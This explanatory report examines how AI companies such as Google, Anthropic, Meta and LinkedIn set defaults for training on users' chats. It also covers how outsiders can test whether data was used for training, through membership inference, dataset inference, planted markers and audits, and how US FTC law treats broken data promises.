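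Google had the same arrangement for its chatbot, Gemini. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), by the community site anoni.net, draws on Google's help pages, which the site checked on 8 November. It found that a setting called Keep Activity was on by default for adults with personal accounts, and that Google trained on their chats while it was on. Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google kept those for up to three years. Users who turned the setting off kept their chats out of training but also lost their saved history, and Google deleted the chats after 72 hours.

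Later that month Google separated the two choices. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that history and training are both off by default under the new settings. This contradicts anoni.net unless the older help pages described only the previous setting, which is quite possible. In that case Google moved its chatbot from opt-out to opt-in, at least for new users. McNeal's report does not make clear whether Google carried over existing users' old settings, as it did with Search.

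The update also reduced privacy for people who had already refused by turning history off. Google will now keep their chats for about two months instead of three days.

### Anthropic: a forced choice with a preset answer

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumers' chats only if they had switched training on. Under its new privacy policy, it could train on them unless the user switched training off. Wheeler (2025) compared the two policies in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in companies' terms.

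Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the same change as "giving users the choice". New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. Existing users could delay the decision until 8 October 2025, but after that, they could not use Claude without choosing. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

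The pop-up made it easier to agree to training than to refuse. A news report from the time, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, describes a large heading about updated terms, with the sentence about training in smaller print beside a switch that Anthropic had preset to "On". The wording reproduced in the report invited people to accept the updated terms that day. A user in a hurry could agree to training and five years of storage with one click, believing that she had only accepted new terms.

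This design has elements of both opt-in and opt-out, as does Min's description of it as an "opt-in ask" that gives Anthropic access "unless users disable the setting". Under an ordinary opt-out, people who never open the email stay in. Anthropic put the question to everyone who kept using the product, which is considerably better, but it preselected the option that gave it access.

Anthropic was more careful with old data than Google was. Its new terms covered only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Resuming an old chat seems to bring in its earlier messages as well, because Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the material it may use as "the entire related conversation". Someone who reopened an old chat about a divorce to ask one more question might not expect the earlier messages to be included.

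People who refused to let Anthropic train on their chats kept the same features and the existing 30-day retention period. For people who agreed, Anthropic extended the period to five years, which it said would support model development and safety work. People who agree can later switch training off, and Anthropic says it will then leave both their old and new chats out of future training.

This change was an announced choice on the four-grade scale, and the clearest example among the changes described here. However, because the switch was preset, it is doubtful how many people really chose. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 kept the control.

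### Meta: notice without a way to refuse

In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalize ads and other content on Facebook and Instagram. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the change, and that users in the United States and other parts of the world could not opt out. Because the secondary purpose is advertising, the problem of undoing a trained model does not arise in the same way. But the chats may be more revealing than the likes and clicks Meta already used, since people ask a chatbot about things they would not post.

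Meta had announced the change in October, and 36 civil-society organisations wrote to the FTC asking it to suspend the programme. The only option for users who objected was to stop talking to Meta's AI. Naidu's comparison does not cover whether Meta also used chats from before December.

The four grades don't cover this case because they are based on the assumption that a company open enough to announce a new use will also let people refuse it. Meta told people in advance but gave most of them no choice. The announcement informed people better than small print would have, but most were no more able to stop the new use.

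Meta's next attempt came in October 2026, when it published new commercial terms for companies that advertise or sell through its services. Cole (2026) explains in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* that business accounts would have had to let Meta "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to develop and train its products. A newspaper with a Facebook page could have unknowingly licensed its articles by linking to them. The part Cole quotes has no date limit, so the terms would presumably have covered the newspaper's archive as well as new articles.

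The terms were due to start on 30 October. After journalists and other users protested, Meta moved the date to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". Legal experts told Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that the permission was still broad. A Norwegian court then temporarily suspended the terms in a case that 180 media companies supported, and the UK's competition authority said it would investigate. Meta paused the change in early November, before it took effect.

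Unlike most users, the publishers had their own work at stake, lawyers to read the terms, and front pages where they could run the story. A letter went to the FTC on behalf of Meta's AI users, but there were no reports of Meta changing course.

### LinkedIn: the setting came before the terms

In September 2024, users of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, noticed a setting, already switched on, that let the company train generative AI on their data. Cox (2024), in *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms of Service*, reported for 404 Media that LinkedIn had not yet updated its privacy policy to cover this use. The company did so soon afterwards.

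LinkedIn's disclosure to people who were active before the update rates as silence, or very close to it, because a switch deep in the settings is not much of a notice. After the update, the disclosure rates as small print with an opt-out. Users who opted out kept the full service, but LinkedIn's help page said that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place".

LinkedIn at first excluded European users from its AI training. In 2025 it extended the training to profile data and public posts from users in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong. Naidu found that these users again had to opt out manually, though they at least had advance notice. But a LinkedIn profile records someone's career, so much of what the company wanted to train on was years old and had been written to find a job or impress a client.

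### Work files on personal accounts

Employers usually get better terms than consumers. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, its government and education products, or companies that build on its models. Google says it does not use search history from school and university accounts to train generative models. A large customer can negotiate a contract and take its business elsewhere, and would be alarmed to find its product plans in a training set.

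However, the account someone uses, not the content, determines whether their data is treated as work or consumer data. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code, its programming tool, when people use it with a personal subscription. Two engineers could work on the same confidential program, one through the company's account and the other through her own. Anthropic could train on the second engineer's sessions if she had left the training setting on, and her employer might never know that she had been asked to allow it.

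Connected apps create a similar problem. Claude can read files from services such as Google Drive. Anthropic says it does not train on the raw content it gets that way, but it may train on text the user pastes from the same file into the chat. Google, however, may train generative models on data from apps such as Gmail and Drive when people connect them to its AI search mode. Disconnecting an app does not delete data already in the search history. A colleague's email could enter that history without the colleague's consent.

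### Policies compared across companies and countries

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, is the most systematic comparison of chatbot policies. It covers six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers wrote questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law and answered them for each company from its privacy policy and related documents. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

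The word "appeared" is important because the study could examine only the companies' written policies. These often left out essential information, and a researcher cannot tell from them which chats actually enter a training run. A company with vague terms and cautious engineers would look worse in such a study than it is, and another company could look better than it is.

The study's finding that all six developers train by default no longer holds if McNeal is right about Gemini's new settings. OpenAI, which most of the Canadian regulators faulted for not obtaining express consent, still had training on by default for consumer accounts in July 2026, according to Min. Anthropic's preset switch also fits the study's description.

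The terms now in force set more specific retention periods than "indefinitely" suggests, though the periods are long. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training. Google lets people have their search history deleted automatically after three, 18 or 36 months, or keep it for as long as they like. Google also keeps the data it uses for training for up to four years, after disconnecting it from the account. A user who picks three months might reasonably think that Google will have nothing left after that.

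The position on children has changed less clearly. The Stanford group noted that Anthropic barred people under 18 from having accounts but did not require users to prove their age. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to ask users to confirm their age or identity. This may keep some children's chats out of training, depending on how often the company asks. Google's exclusion of school accounts does not protect children when they use a parent's phone instead.

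Naidu, writing for Open Terms Archive, compares countries instead of companies. Naidu tracked changes in large technology companies' policies during 2025 and found that the companies collected more data for AI while treating users differently depending on where they lived. The best examples are Meta's advertising change and LinkedIn's delayed expansion. Naidu attributes the differences to regulation and how strictly authorities enforce it. That is probably right for Meta, which had little other reason to leave out the EU, the UK and South Korea together. The LinkedIn case suggests that strict rules sometimes delay a practice and add an opt-out without preventing it.

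The pattern still held for Meta in October 2026, when Cole reported that people in the EU and the UK could object to some uses of their information for AI. Google's two November controls are an exception, because Google is offering them worldwide after criticism from users and advocates. Public pressure can apparently lead a company to offer better settings even where the law doesn't require them.

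### What an opt-out leaves untouched

Companies' terms still allow them to train on some of what a person writes after she switches training off, though she may assume otherwise. The exceptions differ between companies.

| After the user refuses | Claude | Google's search services |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier chats or searches | Anthropic leaves them out of future training | Google can still use them until she deletes them |
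| Data already used | Stays in finished models and in training runs that have begun | Google keeps training data for up to four years, disconnected from her account |
| Feedback she gives | Anthropic may train on it and keeps the whole conversation for up to five years | Google may train on it |
| Safety and security | Anthropic may train safety models on chats flagged for review | Google still collects data not associated with her account to keep its services safe |

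Data already used for training is the hardest exception to avoid. Anthropic tells users that switching training off does not remove their chats from runs in progress or from models it has finished training. Removing one person's data from a large model is so hard that no developer could easily promise more. An opt-out therefore becomes less valuable with each training run that a user misses, and a user who overlooks a notice for six months can't withdraw her chats from runs that used them in that time.

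The feedback exception is easier to fix and more likely to surprise people. Claude shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers. Someone who has switched training off might press thumbs-down because an answer about her medication was wrong. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation, separates it from her user ID, and may train on it. Anthropic does show her a notice when she gives the feedback, which helps, but most people would think of a thumbs-down as a comment on one answer. A company could limit the exception to that answer or ask separately about the rest of the conversation.

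Safety review has the strongest justification. A developer that wants to detect scams or attempts to build weapons needs examples of them, and people who misuse a model would be the first to opt out. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for the team that enforces its usage policy. It keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven. But automated systems make mistakes, and could flag a conversation with a novelist writing about a poisoning or a nurse asking about overdoses. The user's privacy setting would not prevent this use of the conversation.

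Google makes a similar exception for Gemini. Google (2026) explained in its May terms that even when activity was off, it would still use chats to protect itself, its users and the public, including with the help of human reviewers. The activity settings also did not control whether Google processed chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

A user can also turn off the wrong setting. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that turning off history in Search does not affect Chrome, Gemini, YouTube or Google Assistant, which save history under other settings. For a single sensitive question, Claude users have the simpler option of an Incognito chat, which Anthropic does not use to improve the model even if training is on.

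### How far the default decides the outcome

Experiments outside AI suggest that default settings strongly affect people's choices. Bellman, Johnson and Lohse (2001), in *To Opt-In or Opt-Out? It Depends on the Question*, asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About half were enrolled when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with nearly all when they had to tick a box to say no. The people were similar and the decision was the same, so at least four in ten of those enrolled under the second version were there because of the form's design.

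Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. On average, a default moved choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a large effect for such a simple intervention. The effect varied widely, and some defaults did nothing. Defaults tended to work better when people took them as a recommendation, or felt they already had what they would give up by switching. Both could apply when a trusted company presets a switch to "On" under a sentence about improving its models.

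These studies did not test AI training, and people may care more about their chats than about survey invitations. In the closest real case, Everalbum's pop-up, about a quarter of people refused even a photo feature, so the share who would refuse training could well be higher. Anthropic's announcement and Google's help pages do not give the share of users who have switched training off. That figure would be easy to publish, and it would show whether a preset switch reflects what people want or mainly whether they noticed it.

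Anthropic said that users who let it use their data would help its models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and help its safety systems catch harmful content while flagging fewer harmless conversations. Google says that training on users' history improves the quality of its services. Min sees a wider industry shift from training on text scraped from the web to training on people's everyday use of digital services. This makes technical sense because chats, unlike published web pages, also show what a person wanted and whether the answer satisfied them.

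Outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons for the opt-out default. The best one is probably that opt-in would draw a less varied group of users, with too many enthusiasts and too few nervous beginners. Competition matters too. Wheeler notes that the 2025 change put Anthropic alongside other major providers that already used opt-out, and a company that asks first may have less data than rivals that don't.

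These are reasons for wanting many ordinary users to take part, and a default achieves that. But it does so largely by including people who have not thought about the question, so it is difficult to call the result consent. Anthropic was already making every active user answer, so it could have left the switch unset and required them to choose "On" or "Off". That would have avoided most of the bias towards enthusiasts without choosing for anyone, though more people would probably have said no.

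## How outsiders can check what data trained a model

A user who opts out of training has to trust that the company complied, because the chatbot works the same either way and its answers are poor evidence. If she asks whether it was trained on her conversations, it will give a plausible reply, but its weights contain no list of training texts to base it on. If it mentions her sister's name, the software may have just given it her saved history, which involves no training. If it can't complete a sentence from her clinic note, the note may still have been used for training, because language models memorise only some of their training text.

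A single text also leaves only a very faint trace in a model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this trace by repeating a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the training data. They added thousands of documents that the released version had not been trained on. Training on a document once made its tokens (words or pieces of words) about 2% more probable on average, relative to a similar document they had left out, which is too small a difference to notice in a conversation.

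Outsiders therefore need either the company's records or a statistical test of the model.

### Leaks, official demands and lawsuits

Employees know what their company trains on, so the most direct way to find out is for one of them to tell a reporter. A leaked email can show who asked for the data, who agreed and when. It is weaker evidence that the data reached a finished model, since the person who saw the transfer may not know whether it did. Without a leak, reporters can ask the company or notice a connection that others had missed, as Trouw did with the Pokémon Go scans. But reporting depends on somebody becoming curious, which took years in OkCupid's case.

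Regulators can demand documents and sworn answers, which can prove what a company's files contain. The FTC's account of Everalbum's training datasets, for example, was far more detailed than anything the press had obtained. But such demands are slow, and companies resist them, as Match did for years. Regulators also depend on the company's own description of its systems. The Canadian offices, for instance, learned from OpenAI itself how it had filtered ChatGPT conversations.

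Private claimants can get similar material through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. This may include the training data, which an expert can search to establish whether it contains a particular text. However, the case has to last long enough, and the Illinois suit against Clarifai ended before the court could decide what the company had done with the photos. Judges also often restrict who may see confidential evidence, and a settlement can keep it from the public permanently.

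### Access requests and old terms

Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states let people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. A user can make this access request without a lawyer, and European law also entitles them to know what the company uses the data for. A useful reply would show that the voice-notes company still has the clinic recording and lists training among the recording's uses.

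When a user asks a company what data it holds about her, a reply that mentions no training data proves much less than one that does. A company that disconnects training data from accounts, as OpenAI and Google have done, may truthfully answer that it finds nothing more under her name, even though her words are in the training files. Disconnecting the data protects her from curious employees, but it also makes it harder to find out whether her data was used for training.

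Comparing old and new terms takes even less work, and anyone can do it if somebody has saved the old version. The comparison shows when a company gave itself permission to train on user data, but not when training began. A researcher who relied on LinkedIn's policy, for example, would have dated the start of training too late. A company may also claim a broad permission that it never uses.

### How membership inference works

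Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed it for models that sort records into categories, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. For a language model, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on the text. The model gives a probability for each token, given the tokens before it. The tester takes the logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results. A low loss means that the model found the text easy to predict.
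2. Compute the loss of a reference model, ideally one that is similar in every way but did not train on the text, and subtract the first loss from the second. A birthday greeting has a low loss in almost any model, so the loss by itself mostly measures how ordinary the text is.
3. Choose a threshold, and flag every text whose difference exceeds it.
4. Try the test on texts whose status is known. The true positive rate is the share of members (texts in the training data) that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake.

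Suppose the transcript of the clinic note has a loss of 2.9 in the suspect model and 3.0 in the reference model. The difference is 0.1, so a tester who sets the threshold at 0.08 would flag the note. A higher threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more members. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

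### Results on language models

Several papers from 2023 to 2025 reported an AUC of about 0.8 for tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data. Most compared texts from before the model's training cutoff with texts written after it, so the two groups also differed in subject and vocabulary. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and others, who beat the published results on such collections with simple classifiers that did not use the model. The published tests may therefore have been detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

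Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether membership inference would succeed with more computing power. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random subsets of the same web text, and used 128 of them as references for each test. Under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the billion-parameter model it was only 0.553. Repetition helped, raising the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

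In the OLMo experiment, the tester had an even better reference. Banaei and colleagues paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and inserted one of each pair at random. The reference was the released model, which had been trained on the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents. No real outsider would have a reference so similar to the model being tested. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of them. Tests without a reference did little better than chance.

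There were exceptions. The test detected 52% of short posts from question-and-answer sites when its threshold was set on posts of the same kind. It detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the groups with several copies were small. Results for chats and voice notes may be closer to those for short posts than to those for papers, but the experiment included neither. The later training that turns such a model into an assistant left 89% of the average trace in place, so a company could not count on it to hide the earlier training.

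Many commercial chatbots are harder to test because they return only text, without word probabilities. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) gets around this by repeatedly having the model continue a text one word at a time and measuring how close its words come to the real ones. This version of the test scored an AUC of 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 0.75 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. But the texts treated as training data described Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016, while those treated as unseen described events from 2025. A model may do better on the older events because many sources in its training data describe them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the test could detect whether one person's chat was used in training.

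Whether a text counts as a member of the training data can also be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a reworded member may keep the sensitive information without matching the original. For example, a user's message could appear in the training data because a friend quoted it in a reply, even though the company excluded the user's own account.

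### One text against a thousand

Even a test with few false positives can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts a model was trained on and 1% of the texts it wasn't, which is slightly better than the main OLMo result. If someone runs it on 10,000 texts, of which the company trained on 1,000, it will flag about 50 of those 1,000 and about 90 of the other 9,000. Only 50 of the 140 flags, or 36%, are correct, so if a user's note is flagged, the company still probably didn't train on it.

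The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how many of the texts the company used. If it had used half of them, 83% of the flags would be correct. When Banaei and colleagues assumed that only 0.2% of the texts tested were in the training data, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct.

The same weak test becomes much more informative when it covers 1,000 texts from one user. It should flag about 50 if the company used all of them and about 10 if it used none. Chance would usually move the second figure by only about three. A tester who accused the company only when the count passed 25 would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, whether or not the company had used the texts.

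This calculation assumes that if the company used none of the user's texts, a false flag on one doesn't make a false flag on another more likely. Real people's writing can easily violate this assumption, because the user may sign off the same way each time, return to the same illness and paste in her earlier messages. If her style happens to be easy for the model to predict for some reason other than training on her texts, the false flags will cluster. A correlation of only 0.05 between the false flags on any two of her texts would increase the typical variation in the count from about 3 to about 22, and a count of 50 would no longer be very surprising. The calculation also assumes that the 1% rate holds for her kind of writing, which the tester may be unable to confirm.

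Pooling is also less useful if the company used only a sample of her texts. If it used 100 of her 1,000 texts, the expected count would be 14, which is hard to tell from 10.

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether a model was fine-tuned on a particular person's data. The test averages the scores of several texts by that person, which need not be the ones used in training. The researchers assumed the texts were independent to simplify the calculation, and acknowledged that emails in a thread may not be. On a small fine-tuned model, the AUC was 0.88 for emails from the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit comments. The Enron set had only 136 senders, so each contributed a large share of the data, and names and signatures made their emails distinctive. The result for a chatbot company with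 millions of customers would probably be closer to the Reddit one. When the researchers gave each artificial Reddit user a ten-token phrase that appeared in all of that user's comments, the AUC rose to 0.65, so a habitual sign-off might make its author easier to detect.

### Tests of whole datasets

Dataset inference applies the same idea to a collection, such as a newspaper's archive or a company's help forum. The tester scores many texts from the suspect collection and from a comparison set known to be absent from the model's training data, then checks whether the suspect texts score higher than chance would explain. In the OLMo experiment, 13 well-matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection. The tester needed 87 pairs with an ordinary published reference model in place of the near-perfect one.

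The test's weak point is its comparison set. Banaei and colleagues took 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data and compared them with posts from question-and-answer sites. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials because the model had trained on similar papers, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

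Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three dataset-level methods on 25 models, mostly with the public question sets that researchers use to grade AI systems. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. The best one worked fairly well when it had an unseen comparison set of the same kind, but could raise false alarms when the two sets differed. Another method, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), generates an artificial comparison set for people who have no suitable texts. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, it failed in most cases. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of where data came from.

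*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an accuser has to show how the model would have behaved without the data, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. The paper rejects even an author's unpublished drafts as a comparison set, because publishing the final version may have led other people to write about it, and the model may have trained on what they wrote. This objection is much weaker for private notes, which nobody else has read. Few people would go to the trouble, but a user who tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to upload a note or keep it on paper would have a very good comparison set.

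### Markers planted in advance

Planted markers are also convincing because they are chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. When a new model appears, the site computes the model's loss on the real number and on the other numbers it could have drawn, then ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to land at any rank. If the site drew the marker from 1,000 possibilities and the real one comes first, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 1,000. If the site accepts any place in the top five, it is at most 5 in 1,000. The site can calculate this without knowing anything about the rest of the training data.

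A voice-notes customer could check whether a company trained a model on her notes by including a randomly chosen nonsense phrase that she uses nowhere else, then testing whether the model has learned it. If she used a different phrase in each app, she could also tell which app the data came from. But she would have to include the phrase before the training took place. The company may also filter out odd phrases or duplicates, and a single copy may affect the model too little to detect, so failing to find the phrase is not evidence that the company left her data out.

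Most recent work spreads the marker through ordinary wording:

- *LexiMark* (2025) substitutes certain words throughout a dataset. When a model had trained on 35% of the marked records, a sample of 50 members and 50 non-members was enough for a statistically significant result.
- *Leave No TRACE* (2025) rewrites the texts and detects the change from a model's answers alone. The signal survived further training on unmarked text.
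- *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) puts a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate. It worked on four models after fine-tuning.
- *SLIM* (2026) is for a person who controls only a tiny part of the training data. She adds a few altered versions of her own text, which make the model's continuations unstable at that point.

Few customers will rewrite their diaries to check whether a company trained a model on them. Regulators, newspapers and consumer groups are more likely to use such methods, perhaps with test accounts.

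Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof. If a model outputs a long private passage that existed only in one person's account, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. This is the easiest evidence for a judge to understand, but a model will never reproduce most of the texts it was trained on.

### What a developer can show

A company that wants to be believed can offer better evidence than any of these tests. The most basic kind is a data lineage record, which tracks each item from collection to training. For the clinic note, it would list the date, the terms in force, the user's training setting, the filters the note passed and every model trained on it.

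Checking what data trained a model is much easier when the data can be searched, as OLMo's can. Banaei and colleagues needed documents that the model had never seen, so they searched all its released training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates, without having to infer anything from the model's behaviour. A company can't publish its customers' recordings, so somebody would have to search on their behalf. The search would also depend on the company's engineers keeping an accurate record of the training data. If the company gives an outsider a digital fingerprint of that record before training, the outsider can detect later changes, but not an entry that was left out at the start.

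An independent auditor can look for such omissions, for example by picking several hundred accounts with training switched off, searching the training files for their contents, and comparing the official record with the files that the training program actually opened. Planted markers would add a check that doesn't rely on the company's paperwork. The audit won't cover anything outside the contract, such as an older model, a copy on another team's server, or training done after the auditor leaves. The company usually pays for the audit and decides how much of it to publish. Audits of safety frameworks are separate and don't have to cover any of this.

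Private processing restricts what the company can do, so users depend less on its promises. An app can transcribe notes on the phone, or encrypt stored recordings with a key that only the user holds. If a task needs a large model, the phone can send the data to a server whose hardware hides the data from the operator and provides a signed statement of which program is running. If the program's code is public, outsiders can check that it deletes the data after answering.

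This is the best protection against the clinic note ending up in an unexpected dataset, although users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who inspected the code. It covers only data sent through the protected route, and a thumbs-down or an error report may take another. A company can also train on notes that none of its employees can open. In federated learning, for example, each phone uses its own data to calculate adjustments to a shared model and sends back only the adjustments. This keeps strangers from listening, but it doesn't settle whether users gave permission for the training.

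### Public summaries of training data

Two recent laws require the developers they cover to disclose some information about their training data. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on user data with two main yes-or-no questions: whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. A developer that answers yes to the second must describe those products in general terms and give the type of data, such as text or audio.

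By answering truthfully, Google would have told its users plainly what its email mentioned only in passing. But the section has no questions about how many people's data the company used, when they provided it or whether they agreed. It also leaves out customer data used to fine-tune models for specific purposes. It would probably not cover face recognition like Everalbum's at all, because that is not a general-purpose model.

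The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it will not check whether particular content went into the model.

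Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus got the highest grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, and it lacked the section on user data. The grades were based on the documents alone, so a neat and complete summary could score well even if one of its answers was false.

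Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post what a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) calls a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering twelve topics. These include sources, collection periods and whether the data contains personal information, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). A reader can compare the collection period with the terms in force at the time to help detect a retroactive change. But a developer can truthfully report that its data includes personal information without telling any particular customer whether hers is included.

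Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law just before it took effect, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's analysis, stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech and helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The trade-secret argument has some force against publishing the exact makeup of a dataset, but it is much less persuasive against telling customers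 that the dataset includes their messages.

Google objects more broadly, arguing in a June 2026 policy paper quoted by PYMNTS that regulation should "address outputs, not inputs" and deal with specific harms. That approach may work for some copyright disputes, in which a publisher can compare a chatbot's answer with its article, but it works badly for secondary uses of private data. Ever's customers objected to what the company had done with their family photos, and they could have examined the face-recognition system's results for years without learning that their photos had trained it.

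## How US law treats broken data promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American who learns that a company trained a model on her data may struggle to name a law that the company broke. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every kind of business. The ban works well against a company that broke its promises, but much less well against one that promised little.

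### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (2025) treats a company's conduct as deceptive if what the company says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

The FTC can judge a company by its own privacy policy. Few customers read the policy, but it is a public statement about their data that the FTC can compare with what the company did. For example, training on customers' recordings would make a voice-notes company's policy false if the policy said recordings would be used only for the customer's own notes, but not if it said they might be used to develop the company's services.

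A company can also mislead people with a true but incomplete account, for example by asking for a recording to transcribe it without saying it will also use the recording for training. The FTC made this kind of argument against Facebook and Twitter. Facebook asked users for their phone numbers to help secure their accounts, and the FTC alleged in 2019 that the company had not told them it would also use the numbers for advertising. In 2022 the FTC made a similar allegation against Twitter, which had collected phone numbers or email addresses for security from more than 140 million users and let advertisers match them against customer lists. Both companies had described the primary purpose accurately, and both settled.

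A practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. If the voice-notes company secretly trained on the clinic note, the customer could hardly have avoided any injury, but the injury itself is harder to show. The FTC has traditionally looked for lost money or a risk to health or safety, and distress alone is not ordinarily enough. The customer couldn't put a figure on her loss from the use of one recording among several million, and the company would argue that everyone's transcriptions had improved.

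The law therefore gives companies an incentive to protect themselves by writing privacy policies that promise little and reserve broad rights. Even in its case against Everalbum, the FTC relied on the company's promises about face recognition and deletion, not on the training itself.

Small print does not always protect companies, however. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies can't correct a false impression with a disclosure buried in their terms of service. The statement is about chatbots that companies have secretly designed to put another goal ahead of accuracy, but the same reasoning would fit hidden training quite well if the FTC chose to apply it.

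### Why a first violation rarely brings a fine

Section 5 sets no fine for a first violation. The FTC can seek fines when a company breaches an existing order, or breaks a rule or statute that carries its own penalties, such as the children's online privacy law, COPPA. It can also seek fines when a company knowingly does something the FTC has already ruled unlawful in a contested case against someone else. That last power is of little use against AI training, because companies nearly always settle privacy cases before a ruling.

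Facebook and Twitter paid large penalties because both were already under FTC orders, from 2012 and 2011. OkCupid, which had no earlier order against it, paid nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* includes Facebook's $5 billion penalty among the results of the FTC's Section 5 powers. But Facebook's use of phone numbers was one allegation among many, and the FTC treated it as a new deception rather than a breach of the old order, so the $5 billion doesn't show how much that use cost Facebook. Twitter's $150 million penalty is a better guide, and works out to a little over a dollar for each user who had provided contact details.

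The FTC used to make up for the lack of fines by asking courts to make companies give up money they had earned from the conduct. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the provision the FTC had been using doesn't allow this. The FTC can still seek compensation for consumers, but only after completing its own administrative case and any appeals. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that mentioned training somewhere in its terms could reasonably argue that its conduct didn't meet that standard.

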